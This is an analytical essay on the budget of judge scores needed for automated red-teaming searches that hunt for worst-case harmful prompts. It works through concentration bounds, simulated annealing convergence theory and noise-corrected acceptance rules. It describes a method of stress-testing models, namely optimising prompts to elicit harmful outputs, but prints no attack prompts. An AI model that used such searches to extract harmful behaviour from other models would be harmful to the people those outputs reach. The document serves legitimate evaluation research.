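# How many noisy judge scores a search for worst-case prompts needs

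## The search, the judge and the cost of one score

Automated red-teaming uses software, usually a second language model, to look for inputs that make a language model behave badly, such as through deception, help with a crime, or agreement with a user's delusions. Much of this behaviour appears only in particular contexts that a fixed list of test questions tends to miss, so red-teamers search for those contexts. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 papers and described the automated methods as search problems, each with a space of prompts, a goal, and a way of moving from one prompt to the next.

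A common goal is to find the worst-case prompt, the one that draws the most harmful behaviour out of the model under test (the target model). Reading a prompt is not enough to tell how harmful its effects will be, so the search has to send it to the target model and pass the response to a judge, another language model that returns a harm score between 0 and 1. Sending the same prompt again may produce a different score. If a search ends with a prompt that scored 0.9, that score therefore contains some error, and how far to trust it depends on how many measurements it is based on.

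### The loop

Stripped of detail, the search goes like this:

1. Propose a prompt, usually by altering one that the search already holds.
2. Send it to the target model and draw one response.
3. Have the judge score the response.
4. Compare the score with that of the prompt in hand, and keep one of the two prompts.
5. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one scored trial, which consists of one fresh response and one judge call on it. Scored trials are the natural unit for a budget because the model calls cost money. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a fixed query budget in its problem definition, along with requirements on diversity and coverage.

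Real systems use more elaborate versions of this loop. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) builds on Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model plays the user, extends a conversation turn by turn, and decides when to continue or roll back. Its version keeps four conversations going at a time. For each, the auditor proposes two next turns, the target model replies to all eight, and the program keeps the four branches with the highest forecast of harm still to come. After twelve turns the audit has used 96 replies. A judge then scores every point in the conversations, and the highest score is the audit's result. The conversation so far serves as the prompt, so scoring it again would mean keeping the earlier turns fixed and sampling the last reply again.

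### Where chance comes in

The target model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with the same prompt on another. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attack prompts and ran each 50 times against the same target, with a judge marking every attempt as a success or a failure. Many prompts had success rates near zero, while others had much higher rates. A single attempt separates the two groups poorly, because a weak prompt sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails.

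The judge also adds randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give a made-up example with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, and a judge that labels each borderline response harmful half the time. The judge can then label 100% of the responses harmful in one scoring and 70% of the same responses harmful in another.

The search itself also involves chance in its starting point, its proposals and some of its decisions to keep or discard, so two runs with the same budget can finish at different prompts even if every score is exact. Jao and Lampinen ran ten replicate audits for every combination of method, model size and behaviour. Repeating trials on one prompt does not reduce this variation, so the search needs more prompts or more runs.

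Repeated trials average out random variation in both the responses and the judge's scoring, provided that each trial draws a new response. Suppose that the scores of a prompt's responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that judge noise, the part of the judge's error that changes on rescoring, adds an independent 0.15. One scored trial then has a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25. Judging a single response a hundred times would nearly remove the 0.15 but would not reduce the 0.20. A judge may also have a bias, an error that stays the same each time it scores a given response, and repeated trials do not reduce it.

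### The problem in symbols

Let X be the set of prompts that the search may use. With a cap on length, X is finite, though hardly in a way that helps: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word-pieces that language models read) and a length of 50 tokens give 10²⁵⁰ prompts. For a prompt x, let S(x) be the score from one trial, which is random, and let f(x) be its expected value, the average over endlessly many trials. The problem is to find

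x* = the x in X that maximises f(x) = E[S(x)].

If the judge has no bias, f(x) is the prompt's true score, which is the average harm score an error-free judge would give its responses. With a biased judge, the search maximises something slightly different from harm, and nothing in the mathematics shows this.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, frame the choice of prompts for ordinary tasks in the same way, with the text as the decision variable, the expected score as the objective, and each evaluation as one sample from a random system. They also point out that two properties optimisers often rely on cannot readily be assumed for text. These are convexity, which rules out false peaks, and Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the score can change between one prompt and a similar one. Without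 Lipschitz continuity, one prompt's score puts no firm limit on the score of a similar prompt.

Simulated annealing, the classical method for problems like this, is usually described as minimising a cost, so we define the cost of a prompt as J(x) = 1 − f(x). A prompt with an average harm of 0.60 has a cost of 0.40, and the most harmful prompt has the lowest cost. *Convergence rate of a simulated annealing algorithm with noisy observations* (Bouttier and Gavra, 2017) treats the same kind of problem, finding the member of a large finite set with the lowest expected cost when every evaluation is noisy. Its example is the flight path of an airliner under uncertain conditions.

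### Simulated annealing with exact scores

Suppose for now that f(x) could be measured without error. A simple local search makes a small edit to the current prompt, keeps it if the harm goes up, and otherwise undoes it. This search gets stuck at any prompt more harmful than all its neighbours, even if a far more harmful one lies five edits away. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, took a remedy from physics, where slow cooling lets a solid settle into a low-energy state. The search sometimes accepts an edit that lowers the harm, but does so less often as it proceeds.

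The rule has one parameter, the annealing temperature T. From the current prompt x, propose a neighbour y. If J(y) ≤ J(x), move to y. Otherwise compute the loss, J(y) − J(x), and move to y with probability

exp(−loss/T).

If the current prompt has a harm of 0.60 and a candidate has a harm of 0.52, their costs are 0.40 and 0.48, so the loss is 0.08. At T = 0.1 the acceptance probability is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. MIT's *Simulated Annealing* (2015), a set of course notes, explains that the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is no greater than the acceptance probability. With a draw of 0.30, it would move to the less harmful prompt. Later in the search, at T = 0.02, the same loss gives an acceptance probability of exp(−4), or about 0.018, so the program would almost always keep the current prompt.

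Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, first consider a search with constant T. If moves in both directions between neighbours are equally likely to be proposed, the search in the long run visits each prompt with a frequency proportional to exp(−J(x)/T). For two prompts whose harm differs by 0.1, the search visits the more harmful one e (about 2.7) times as often at T = 0.1, and e⁵ (about 148) times as often at T = 0.02. As T approaches zero, the search spends practically all its time on the prompts with the lowest J(x). But a search that starts at a low T may take an extremely long time to reach these frequencies, so annealing starts with a high T and lowers it, and its guarantees hold only if it does so slowly enough. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also advise keeping a record of the best candidate so far, in case the search moves away from it. This has no drawback when scores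 are exact, but when they are noisy the record will favour prompts that scored too well by chance.

Prompt researchers already use the method. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) applies it to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that look dangerous, and lowers T linearly from a starting value to a final one. *DLPO* (2025) uses it to improve prompts for ordinary tasks, with accuracy on a training set as the score. Both maximise a score, so their formulas use the gain in score where the rule above uses the equivalent quantity, minus the increase in cost. *EVOREFUSE* applies the formula for exact scores, although its score is noisy because it is an average over random samples.

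A language model's sampling temperature controls how random its output is and is unrelated to the annealing temperature T. Freenor and colleagues, for instance, ran their attack generator, target and judge all at a sampling temperature of 1. Raising the sampling temperature of the target or the judge changes the scores, while raising T changes only how the search uses them.

### What one score costs

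No finite number of trials can establish that a prompt is exactly the worst. The runner-up might trail it by 0.001, and telling those two apart by the method below would take some 7.4 million trials for each. Nor can any number of trials give certainty, since a long run of lucky scores always has some probability. A usable answer therefore needs two tolerances. The accuracy ε is how far below the best achievable score the returned prompt may fall. The failure probability δ is the chance that the search misses that accuracy, so that its confidence is 1 − δ. In symbols, the search should return a prompt x̂ for which

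P[f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

A guarantee of "within 0.1 of the worst" is useless if it fails half the time, and adding "with 95% confidence" doesn't help unless it is clear what the 95% refers to.

The simplest part of the bill is the cost of measuring one prompt that was fixed in advance. The tool for this is an inequality from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a paper of 1963 that Springer reprinted in 1994. It limits how far the sum of independent random quantities can stray from its expected value, and all it needs to know about each quantity is its range. In the general form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, the probability that a sum misses its expected value by t or more, in either direction, is at most 2 exp(−2t²/R), where R is the sum of the squared ranges. Scores from 0 to 1 each have a range of 1, so for n trials R = n.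 An error of ε in the average is an error of nε in the sum. Putting t = nε gives

P[|average of n scores − f(x)| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 trials.

| Accuracy for one prompt | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 47 | 67 |
| ±0.1 | 185 | 265 |
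| ±0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of scores needed by less than half, while halving ε quadruples it. Freenor and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times, for 19,200 trials in all, and at 95% confidence the inequality guarantees each success rate only to within ±0.19. One of Jao and Lampinen's audits used 96 replies, about half of what the formula requires for a single prompt.

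Hoeffding's figure is high because it allows for the largest possible spread of scores, where a prompt scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Fewer trials are enough if the spread is known to be smaller. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the usual 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.25/√n shrinks to 0.1 at about 25 trials. But a searcher seldom knows the spread for an untried prompt, and the scores of worst-case prompts may well vary widely.

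A running example makes the competing budgets comparable. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a single scored trial has a standard deviation of 0.25. The search should come within ε = 0.1 of the worst prompt with a failure probability of δ = 0.05. The near-worst fraction η, the share of prompts close enough to the worst under some stated way of drawing them, is 1 in 1,000. These are round numbers chosen for calculation, and η is a guess that anyone running a real search would have to justify.

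Noise changes the annealing step for the same two prompts, at 0.60 and 0.52. If each gets one scored trial, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2, about 0.35, which is more than four times the true gap of 0.08. The less harmful prompt scores higher about 41% of the time, and the program then moves to it at any temperature. With exact scores and T = 0.02, the program would move to it about 2% of the time. Giving each prompt 185 trials cuts the 41% to about 0.1%, but a single decision then takes 370 trials, and a search of a thousand steps takes 370,000.

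Three kinds of method from the theory of optimisation under noise can reduce the number of judge scores needed. Bouttier and Gavra use annealing with growing samples, taking a few scores per prompt while the temperature is high and more as it falls and the acceptance rule becomes stricter. A second kind of annealing takes only a few scores at every step, and either corrects the acceptance rule for the noise or reuses scores from earlier steps. The third kind of method draws prompts at random instead of moving from neighbour to neighbour. The number of prompts drawn depends on η, and a bandit method shifts trials towards the prompts that keep scoring high.

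## The case for scoring each prompt more often as the search goes on

Annealing with exact scores comes with a guarantee if the temperature falls slowly enough. How slowly depends on how much harm the search must give up on its way to the best prompt, meaning the most harmful one. Suppose that the current prompt has a harm of 0.60 and the best prompt has 0.90, and that every chain of edits between them passes through some prompt at 0.30 or lower. The search then has to sink at least 0.30 below its starting level before it can get to 0.90. Other starting prompts may require smaller or larger losses. The barrier height m* is the largest of these losses when the search takes the easiest route from each start. In terms of cost,

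m* = the maximum over all prompts y of [H(y) − J(y)],

where H(y) is the highest cost on the way from y to the best prompt, along the route that keeps this peak lowest. If m* is zero, the search can get from any prompt to the best one without the harm ever falling below its starting level.

### How slowly the temperature must fall

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, settled the matter for exact scores. Let the temperature at step k be

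T(k) = c/ln(k + 1).

The probability that the search is at a best prompt then tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the barrier height. Bouttier and Gavra restate this theorem in terms of b = 1/c, but they print the barrier height, m*, where its reciprocal belongs. The condition should be b ≤ 1/m*. If several prompts tie for best, Hajek measures the barrier to whichever is easiest to reach, while Bouttier and Gavra measure it to one fixed best prompt, so m* can be larger than Hajek's barrier.

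Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain why the barrier height m* is the right threshold for c. When a search must lose m* to escape a prompt, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about exp(−m*/T), which equals (k + 1)^(−m*/c) under this cooling rule. If c is at least m*, these probabilities add up to infinity over an endless run, and the search keeps escaping. If c is half of m*, they shrink like 1/k² and have a finite sum, so the search may get stuck for good.

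Logarithmic cooling is very slow. With m* = 0.3 and the fastest permitted schedule, c = 0.3, the temperature reaches 0.1 around step 19, 0.05 around step 400, and 0.02 only after about 3.3 million steps. Practitioners seldom wait that long. In the experiments that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review, Johnson and colleagues multiplied the temperature by a constant factor at each reduction. This cools much faster but has no guarantee under Hajek's theorem.

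### How fast the noise must shrink

When scores are noisy, the search applies the acceptance rule to an estimated loss. Gelfand and Mitter (1989), in *Simulated Annealing with Noisy or Imprecise Energy Measurements*, worked out when the noise makes no difference in the long run. They assumed that the error in the estimated loss follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ(k) that the searcher can reduce during the run. If σ(k) shrinks faster than the temperature, so that σ(k)/T(k) tends to zero, the noisy search converges to the best prompts if and only if the search with exact scores does.

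The reason for comparing noise with temperature is visible in a formula that Gutjahr and Pflug (1996), in *Simulated Annealing for Noisy Cost Functions*, derived for the same kind of noise. If the true loss is L and the estimate has a standard deviation of s, the search accepts the loss with an average probability of

Φ(−L/s) + exp(s²/(2T²) − L/T) × Φ(L/s − s/T),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first term covers cases where noise makes the worse prompt look better. The second contains the exact rule, exp(−L/T), multiplied by exp(s²/(2T²)). This factor depends only on the ratio of noise to temperature, and it approaches 1 only if the ratio approaches zero. Because the acceptance rule is exponential, an underestimate of the loss raises the chance of acceptance by more than an equal overestimate lowers it, so errors that average to zero still make the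 search too willing to accept losses.

In the earlier example of two prompts with harms of 0.60 and 0.52, a search with exact scores at T = 0.02 accepts the loss of 0.08 about 1.8% of the time. With one noisy score per prompt, the search accepts it 43% of the time. With 185 scores per prompt, noise almost never reverses the order of the two prompts, but the search still accepts the loss 4.2% of the time, more than double the correct rate. Lowering the rate to 2.0% takes about 2,000 scores per prompt. To keep the noise in a fixed proportion to the temperature, the search needs four times as many scores per prompt each time the temperature halves.

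Gelfand and Mitter's condition is nevertheless mild. Averaging n scores divides the standard deviation by √n, and the temperature at step k falls like 1/ln k, so the number of scores per prompt only has to grow faster than (ln k)², which is about 48 at step 1,000 and 191 at step 1,000,000. Their theorem also covers errors that are not random, provided they too shrink faster than the temperature. Averaging more scores does not reduce a judge's bias, so a biased judge fails this condition at low enough temperatures.

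Gelfand and Mitter also studied a search that keeps a record of its best prompt so far by adding up the noisy score differences along its path, so old errors stay in the sum. Their proof that the record ends up at a best prompt requires the standard deviation of the noise, summed over all steps, to be finite. If the number of scores per prompt grows as a power of the step number k, that power must be greater than 2. At step 1,000, this means more than a million scores per prompt, up to a constant factor, compared with more than 48 for the search without a record.

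Gutjahr and Pflug have a similarly steep requirement but don't ask for a record. Their theorem requires the standard deviation to fall at least as fast as k^(−γ) for some γ greater than 1, so the number of scores must again grow faster than k². Their condition differs from Gelfand and Mitter's because their proof adds up the gaps between the noisy and the exact transition probabilities over the whole run and requires a finite total, while Gelfand and Mitter only need the ratio of those probabilities to approach 1. The hardest case in the sum is a tie between neighbouring prompts, where even slight noise sometimes makes an equal candidate look worse. If neighbours never tie, the standard deviation only has to fall like 1/k, so it is enough for the number of scores to grow in proportion to k². Gutjahr and Pflug also prove that the search ends up equally likely to be at any of the tied best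 prompts, which is more than a red-teamer needs if one of those prompts is enough.

Their theorem also requires much slower cooling than Hajek's. They take their schedule from a textbook by Aarts and Korst, where the constant above the logarithm is (L + 1) × Δ. L is now the number of moves needed to reach a best prompt from anywhere, and Δ is the largest difference in score between neighbours. If prompts have 50 tokens, each edit changes one token, and neighbours differ by up to 0.3, the constant is (50 + 1) × 0.3 = 15.3. Hajek's constant, the barrier height, cannot exceed 1 when scores lie between 0 and 1.

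Gutjahr and Pflug relax the assumption of bell-curve noise to allow any error distribution that is symmetric around zero and at least as concentrated there as a suitable bell curve. Judge scores may not meet the symmetry condition. A prompt that succeeds once in twenty attempts has a very lopsided distribution of scores, and the difference between its average score and a stronger prompt's is also lopsided, at least when each average includes few scores.

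### Bouttier and Gavra's algorithm

Convergence in the limit does not tell a red-teamer what to spend. Bouttier and Gavra's contribution, in the version that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2019, is a rate, from which they derive a budget for a given ε and δ. They need no bell curve and no symmetry, only scores within fixed limits, which a judge scoring from 0 to 1 provides. Their algorithm works as follows:

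1. Start at some prompt, with a clock t at zero.
2. Propose a neighbour of the current prompt.
3. Draw a sample size N, equal to 1 plus a random count (from a Poisson distribution) whose average is n(t).
4. Collect N fresh scores for the current prompt and N for the candidate, and average each batch.
5. Apply the annealing rule to the two averages.
6. Advance the clock by a random amount that averages 1, so that t roughly counts the steps.
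7. Update the temperature and return to step 2. When the run ends, return the current prompt.

The sample size is random for the sake of the proof, and Bouttier and Gavra saw no significant difference in practice when they used its expected value instead. Rescoring the current prompt matters more for the total number of scores. The algorithm collects a new batch for that prompt at every step and discards all the earlier ones, even if the search has stayed on the same prompt for fifty steps.

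Two formulas control the run. The number of scores per prompt and the inverse of the temperature are

n(t) = (t + 1)^α and 1/T(t) = b × ln(1 + td).

The searcher chooses three parameters, α, b and d. The batch size grows linearly with α = 1 and quadratically with α = 2. A larger b makes the temperature fall faster, and d stretches or compresses the time scale.

The theorem assumes that the set of prompts is finite, that a series of edits can turn any prompt into any other, and that the proposal rule is reversible. Reversible means that the prompts can be given weights under which moves from x to y balance moves from y to x, for every pair of prompts x and y. Swapping a token for another chosen at random meets this condition. A language model that rewrites prompts may not, since it can be much more likely to change a text in one direction than in the other. Gelfand and Mitter's convergence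 result doesn't need reversibility, because it builds on a theorem by Tsitsiklis that doesn't require it, but it gives no rate.

### Why the batches should grow quadratically

Bouttier and Gavra prove convergence if

m*b < min(1, α/2).

When α is 2 or more, this is nearly Hajek's condition for exact scores. Linear growth halves the limit on b, so the temperature has to stay twice as high at any given time. For m* = 0.3 and d = 1, the lowest allowed temperature at step 1,000 is about 0.043 under quadratic growth and 0.087 under linear growth.

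The condition comes from comparing how fast the search settles with how much cooling and noise disturb it. At a fixed temperature, the search would settle into its long-run visiting frequencies. Barriers slow this settling to a rate proportional to exp(−m*/T), which under the cooling rule falls roughly like t^(−m*b). Cooling keeps changing those frequencies, at a rate that falls like 1/t. Noise adds a disturbance proportional to the ratio of noise to temperature, which falls like ln t/t^(α/2). The settling has to be faster than both disturbances in the long run, so m*b has to be less than 1 and less than α/2.

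Gelfand and Mitter also required the ratio of noise to temperature to vanish, but it could do so at any speed. Bouttier and Gavra's proof requires it to vanish faster than the search's ability to settle does, which turns a logarithmic requirement into a polynomial one.

It also explains why α = 2 is the best choice. Below 2, noise is the larger disturbance, and the searcher has to compensate by cooling more slowly. Above 2, cooling is the larger disturbance, and additional scores bring no faster convergence. The same conclusion follows from the total cost. Leaving out small corrections, the best cooling rate for a given α is b = min(1, α/2)/(m* + ε), and the number of scores is then a fixed base raised to the power

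(α + 1)/min(1, α/2) × (m* + ε)/ε.

The first fraction is 4 for α = 1, 3 for α = 2 and 4 for α = 3. In a run long enough for the guarantee to hold, linear growth therefore needs more scores in total than quadratic growth, because the extra steps from slower cooling add more scores than the smaller batches save.

### The bill with barriers

For α = 2, Bouttier and Gavra's bound on the number of scores is roughly

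(1/d) × (2Γ/δ)^(3(m* + ε)/ε).

Here Γ is a constant that depends on the set of prompts, their scores and the algorithm's settings, and nobody running a search would know its value. The full exponent is larger than 3(m* + ε)/ε by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small, but Γ grows as that amount shrinks.

In the running example, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If we assume a barrier height of 0.3 and set Γ and d to 1, the base is 2/0.05 = 40 and the exponent is 3 × 0.4/0.1 = 12, so the bound is 40¹², or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ trials. The run has 40⁴ steps, about 2.6 million, and by the end each batch contains the square of that number, about 6.6 trillion scores. The number of steps therefore accounts for 4 of the 12 in the exponent, and the noise accounts for the other 8.

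| Barrier height | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| 0.3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.5 | 6.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁴¹ |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence increased the number of scores needed to measure a single prompt by less than half. For the search, with a barrier of 0.3, the same change multiplies the bound on the number of scores by 5¹², about 244 million. Halving ε to 0.05 for greater accuracy raises the exponent from 12 to 21 and the bound at 95% confidence to about 4 × 10³³.

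Getting high confidence from one long run is therefore inefficient, and Bouttier and Gavra mention running several searches in parallel instead. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. With the same constants, the bound for one such run is 4¹², about 17 million trials, and for five it is about 84 million. The reduction in trials comes entirely from the change in δ and doesn't depend on Γ. Bouttier and Gavra point out that the searcher then has to pick the best of the five final prompts from noisy estimates. This uses up some of the accuracy and some of the remaining failure probability, but it takes few trials compared with 84 million.

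The formula for the bound has a gap as well. The theorem behind it multiplies the failure probability by another constant, Γ₂, which measures how rare good solutions are:

Γ₂ = (number of prompts)/(number of prompts within ε of the best) − 1.

When Bouttier and Gavra turn the theorem into a number of scores, they drop Γ₂ from one of two terms in an intermediate lemma and from the final formula altogether. Both the preprint and the journal version have this omission. The final formula follows from the lemma only if Γ is at least as large as Γ₂, and there is no reason to expect Γ₂ to be small for prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 counts as near-worst, with all prompts weighted equally, then Γ₂ is 999. Restoring Γ₂ raises the base from 40 to about 40,000 and the bound from 1.7 × 10¹⁹ to about 1.7 × 10⁵⁵.

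Brute force would take far fewer trials. Suppose the whole set consists of 1,000 prompts, only one of which is good enough. If each prompt gets 2,120 scores, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that all 1,000 averages have errors below 0.05. The prompt with the highest average is then within 0.1 of the best. This takes 2.12 million trials in total, and the annealing bound is nearly 10⁴⁹ times as large.

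Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis made the same complaint about the theory of annealing with exact scores. The constants in such bounds are often much larger than the number of candidates, so the bounds don't even show that annealing is better than checking every candidate. They also note that, for very long runs, a plain random walk's guarantee looks better than annealing's if the aim is just to visit a best candidate at some point. They conclude that this kind of analysis is largely irrelevant to performance in practice. A bound of 10⁵⁵ trials therefore means only that this proof doesn't guarantee success with fewer, and annealing may not need that many.

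### The bill without barriers

The picture changes if m* is zero. The search then never has to climb out of a trap, and it can cool much faster, with the inverse temperature growing almost in proportion to time instead of to its logarithm. Bouttier and Gavra's bound becomes

(2 ln(1/δ)/(dε))³,

where d is now the slope at which the inverse temperature grows. With the same ε and δ and with d = 1, this is (2 × 3.00/0.1)³, or about 215,000 trials. Raising the confidence to 99% brings it to about 781,000, and halving ε multiplies it by eight. A single search with these figures is within reach of an ordinary research budget.

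This calculation also sets the unknown constants to convenient values. The bound applies only after a minimum time, which depends on Γ₂. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is near-worst, the run has to last about 152 time units instead of 60, and the bound rises to about 3.5 million trials. Γ₂ has a much smaller effect here than when there are barriers, because rarity now enters through its logarithm. The slope d matters more. The search must not cool faster than it can move through the set of prompts, and it moves slowly in a large set. At d = 0.1, the basic bound is 215 million trials.

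Bouttier and Gavra count N scores per step, but their algorithm draws N scores for each of two prompts, so they count half the scores it uses. They also assume that every step has the batch size of the last one, which overstates the total about threefold when the batch size grows quadratically. With both corrections, the expected number of trials is about two-thirds of the stated bound, with or without barriers.

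A searcher doesn't know the barrier height of a set of prompts in advance, and raising it from 0 to 0.3 raises the number of trials from 215,000 to 10¹⁹. The barrier height also depends on which edits the search can make. Replacing a whole sentence can jump over a dip that a search changing one word at a time would have to cross, so allowing more kinds of edits can lower m* without changing the scores.

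### What the growth schedules cost in ordinary runs

Red-teamers are more likely to fix the number of steps in advance than to run until a theorem applies. The next table gives the number of trials for these fixed-length runs, counting the scores for both prompts at every step. The first row uses the fixed batch of 185 from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Scores per prompt at step k | Trials for 100 steps | Trials for 1,000 steps | Steps that 370,000 trials can buy |
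|---|---|---|---|
| 185 at every step | 37,000 | 370,000 | 1,000 |
| k (linear growth) | 10,100 | 1,001,000 | 607 |
| k² (quadratic growth) | 676,700 | 667,667,000 | 81 |

Quadratic growth makes long runs impractical. Ten times as many steps require about a thousand times as many scores, and the last ten steps of a 100-step run use about 27% of the total. By step 100 each prompt gets 10,000 scores, which brings the standard deviation of its average down to 0.0025 in the running example. A search that only has to come within 0.1 of the best prompt would seem to need far less precision. The theorem requires it because it covers a temperature that keeps falling forever. A search that stops cooling at some moderate temperature could also stop enlarging its batches, but then neither Hajek's convergence guarantee nor Bouttier and Gavra's would apply.

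Bouttier and Gavra acknowledge that increasing the number of samples at the quadratic rate may be impractical. They suggest that slower growth can be acceptable when the noise is low and the cost function is well behaved.

### How much growth is really necessary

All the conditions on noise above are sufficient, so they don't rule out convergence when batches grow more slowly. The only negative result here is Gutjahr and Pflug's observation that bell-curve noise of constant size prevents convergence, because it keeps the chance of being at an inferior prompt above some fixed level. The batches therefore have to grow for the search to converge under the ordinary acceptance rule, but how fast they must grow is much less settled.

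In the example with a barrier of 0.3, the bound on the number of steps was 2.6 million. Suppose that a search could use batches of about (ln k)² scores, which is the edge of what Gelfand and Mitter's condition allows, and still converge in as many steps. It would need about a billion trials instead of the 10¹⁹ needed at the growth rate for which Bouttier and Gavra can bound the number of steps, a difference of some ten orders of magnitude. Gelfand and Mitter's theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it describes only what happens in the limit. *Making Simulated Annealing Sample Efficient for Discrete Stochastic Optimization* (2020) reports that simple changes to the algorithm substantially reduce the number of samples compared with earlier theory, so at least some of the trials seem to be required by the method and its proof rather than by the problem. Other schemes keep the number of scores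 per step small throughout, and change the acceptance rule or reuse old scores.

Bouttier and Gavra ran experiments that give some idea of what happens in finite runs. They began with a small example from Hajek's paper, with two basins that are hard to leave, and added bell-curve noise of increasing variance to the objective values. For each noise level, they ran the search 1,000 times and counted how often it returned a true optimum. With one score per step, the success rate dropped quickly as the noise increased. When the number of scores per step grew linearly or quadratically, the success rate held steady, and the two schedules did about equally well.

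Their other artificial test used the Ackley function, a standard benchmark with many local minima, in one dimension and at 2,000 points. At a noise variance of 1, linear and quadratic growth again performed about the same. With more noise, quadratic growth did clearly better, and it was the only schedule whose success rate the noise did not affect. They also concluded that batches growing logarithmically are not suitable for every cost function, even when the noise follows a bell curve. This doesn't contradict Gelfand and Mitter, whose guarantee sets no limit on how long the search takes, but it is a reason not to count on the billion-trial figure in a run of practical length.

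In a third test, on an airliner's flight path with three cruising altitudes, the search quickly found a cheap route. Bouttier and Gavra caution that this may reflect the structure of that problem, and they had no competing method to compare the search with. They report that here, too, the search behaved well only if the number of samples increased.

These tests are closer to a red-teamer's situation than the bounds are, but they search 2,000 points on a line, which is very different from searching a set of prompts. In the running example, the standard deviation of one score is 0.25, three times the difference between the two neighbouring prompts. This suggests noise at the higher end of the tested range, where linear growth fell behind. But Bouttier and Gavra plot each schedule's success against the noise level, not against the number of scores used. One 100-step search with quadratic growth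 uses as many scores as 67 searches of the same length with linear growth, and the experiments do not show which option would find the best prompt more often.

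## The case for few scores per step, with the noise corrected or reused

Averaging many scores makes a comparison less random, but the annealing rule then adds randomness back by drawing a number to decide whether to accept a prompt that lost the comparison. When every score costs money, paying for that averaging seems wasteful. A search can instead use the noise in place of the temperature, correct the acceptance rule for the noise, stop each comparison early, or reuse old scores.

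### Noise as a substitute for temperature

A greedy search can get one fresh judge score each for the current prompt and a candidate, then move to the candidate if it scores higher. This search has no temperature setting, but noise sometimes makes it accept a worse candidate. If the candidate's true score is lower by L, and the error in the score difference is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the search accepts the candidate with probability Φ(−L/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

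Ball, Fink and Bowler (2003), in *Stochastic Annealing*, pointed out that this curve closely resembles the logistic rule

1/(1 + exp(L/T)),

an alternative to the usual annealing rule that leads to the same long-run visiting frequencies. Matching the two curves for small losses gives T = √(π/8) × s, or about 0.63s. The best fit over all losses is about 0.59s, and the two acceptance probabilities then never differ by more than 0.01.

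In the running example, s is about 0.35 for single scores, so the noise alone acts like a high temperature, about 0.21. Between two neighbouring prompts whose harm differs by 0.1, the greedy search favours the more harmful one by only about 1.6 to 1. Lowering the effective temperature T to 0.1 takes 5 scores per prompt, and lowering it to 0.02 takes about 108. The number of scores per step grows like 1/T², as Ball and colleagues note, so the early part of the search needs the fewest.

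The number of scores per prompt still grows, but slowly. On the fastest cooling schedule that Hajek's theorem permits for a barrier of 0.3, the temperature at step 1,000 is 0.043, which corresponds to 23 scores per prompt. Bouttier and Gavra's quadratic schedule requires a million at the same step.

Ball and colleagues used the greedy rule to search for model proteins, chains of 27 units, that fold quickly into a given shape. Folding time varies between simulations, so they accepted a mutation whenever a small sample of simulations suggested faster folding. They enlarged the samples as the search went on. The two runs they show found chains that fold nearly as fast as the fastest ones from a separate, extensive search. Bowler, Fink and Ball used the same rule for route planning in *Characterisation of the probabilistic travelling salesman problem*.

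The greedy search stops resembling the logistic rule when losses are large. At an effective temperature of 0.05, the logistic rule accepts a loss of 0.3 about once in 400 attempts, but the greedy search accepts it about once in 4,700. If the only way to reach the best prompt is through one large drop in score, the greedy search will take much longer to find it than its effective temperature suggests. Ball and colleagues don't prove that the search converges. Both prompts also need new scores for each comparison, so that the errors are fresh. A program that scores only the candidate and keeps the current prompt's old score can get stuck on a mediocre prompt that once scored 0.95 by luck.

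### Correcting the acceptance rule

In Gutjahr and Pflug's formula, the factor exp(s²/(2T²)) makes a noisy search too willing to accept losses. Ceperley and Dewing (1999), in *The Penalty Method for Random Walks with Uncertain Energies*, cancel this factor. If D is the estimated loss, their rule accepts a move with probability

min(1, exp(−D/T − s²/(2T²))).

The added term, s²/(2T²), is the penalty. Because the rule caps the probability at 1, it takes a further step to show that the correction is exact. For a true loss of L, the acceptance probability averages out at

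A(L) = Φ(−L/s − s/(2T)) + exp(−L/T) × Φ(L/s − s/(2T)).

The first term comes from estimates so favourable that the rule accepts them outright, and the second from all the others. Replacing L with −L gives the move in the opposite direction. This swaps the two Φ values, and A(−L) is exactly exp(L/T) times A(L). Exact annealing has the same ratio between the two directions, and this ratio determines how often the search visits each prompt in the long run. At a constant temperature, noisy scores therefore give exactly the same long-run frequencies as perfect ones.

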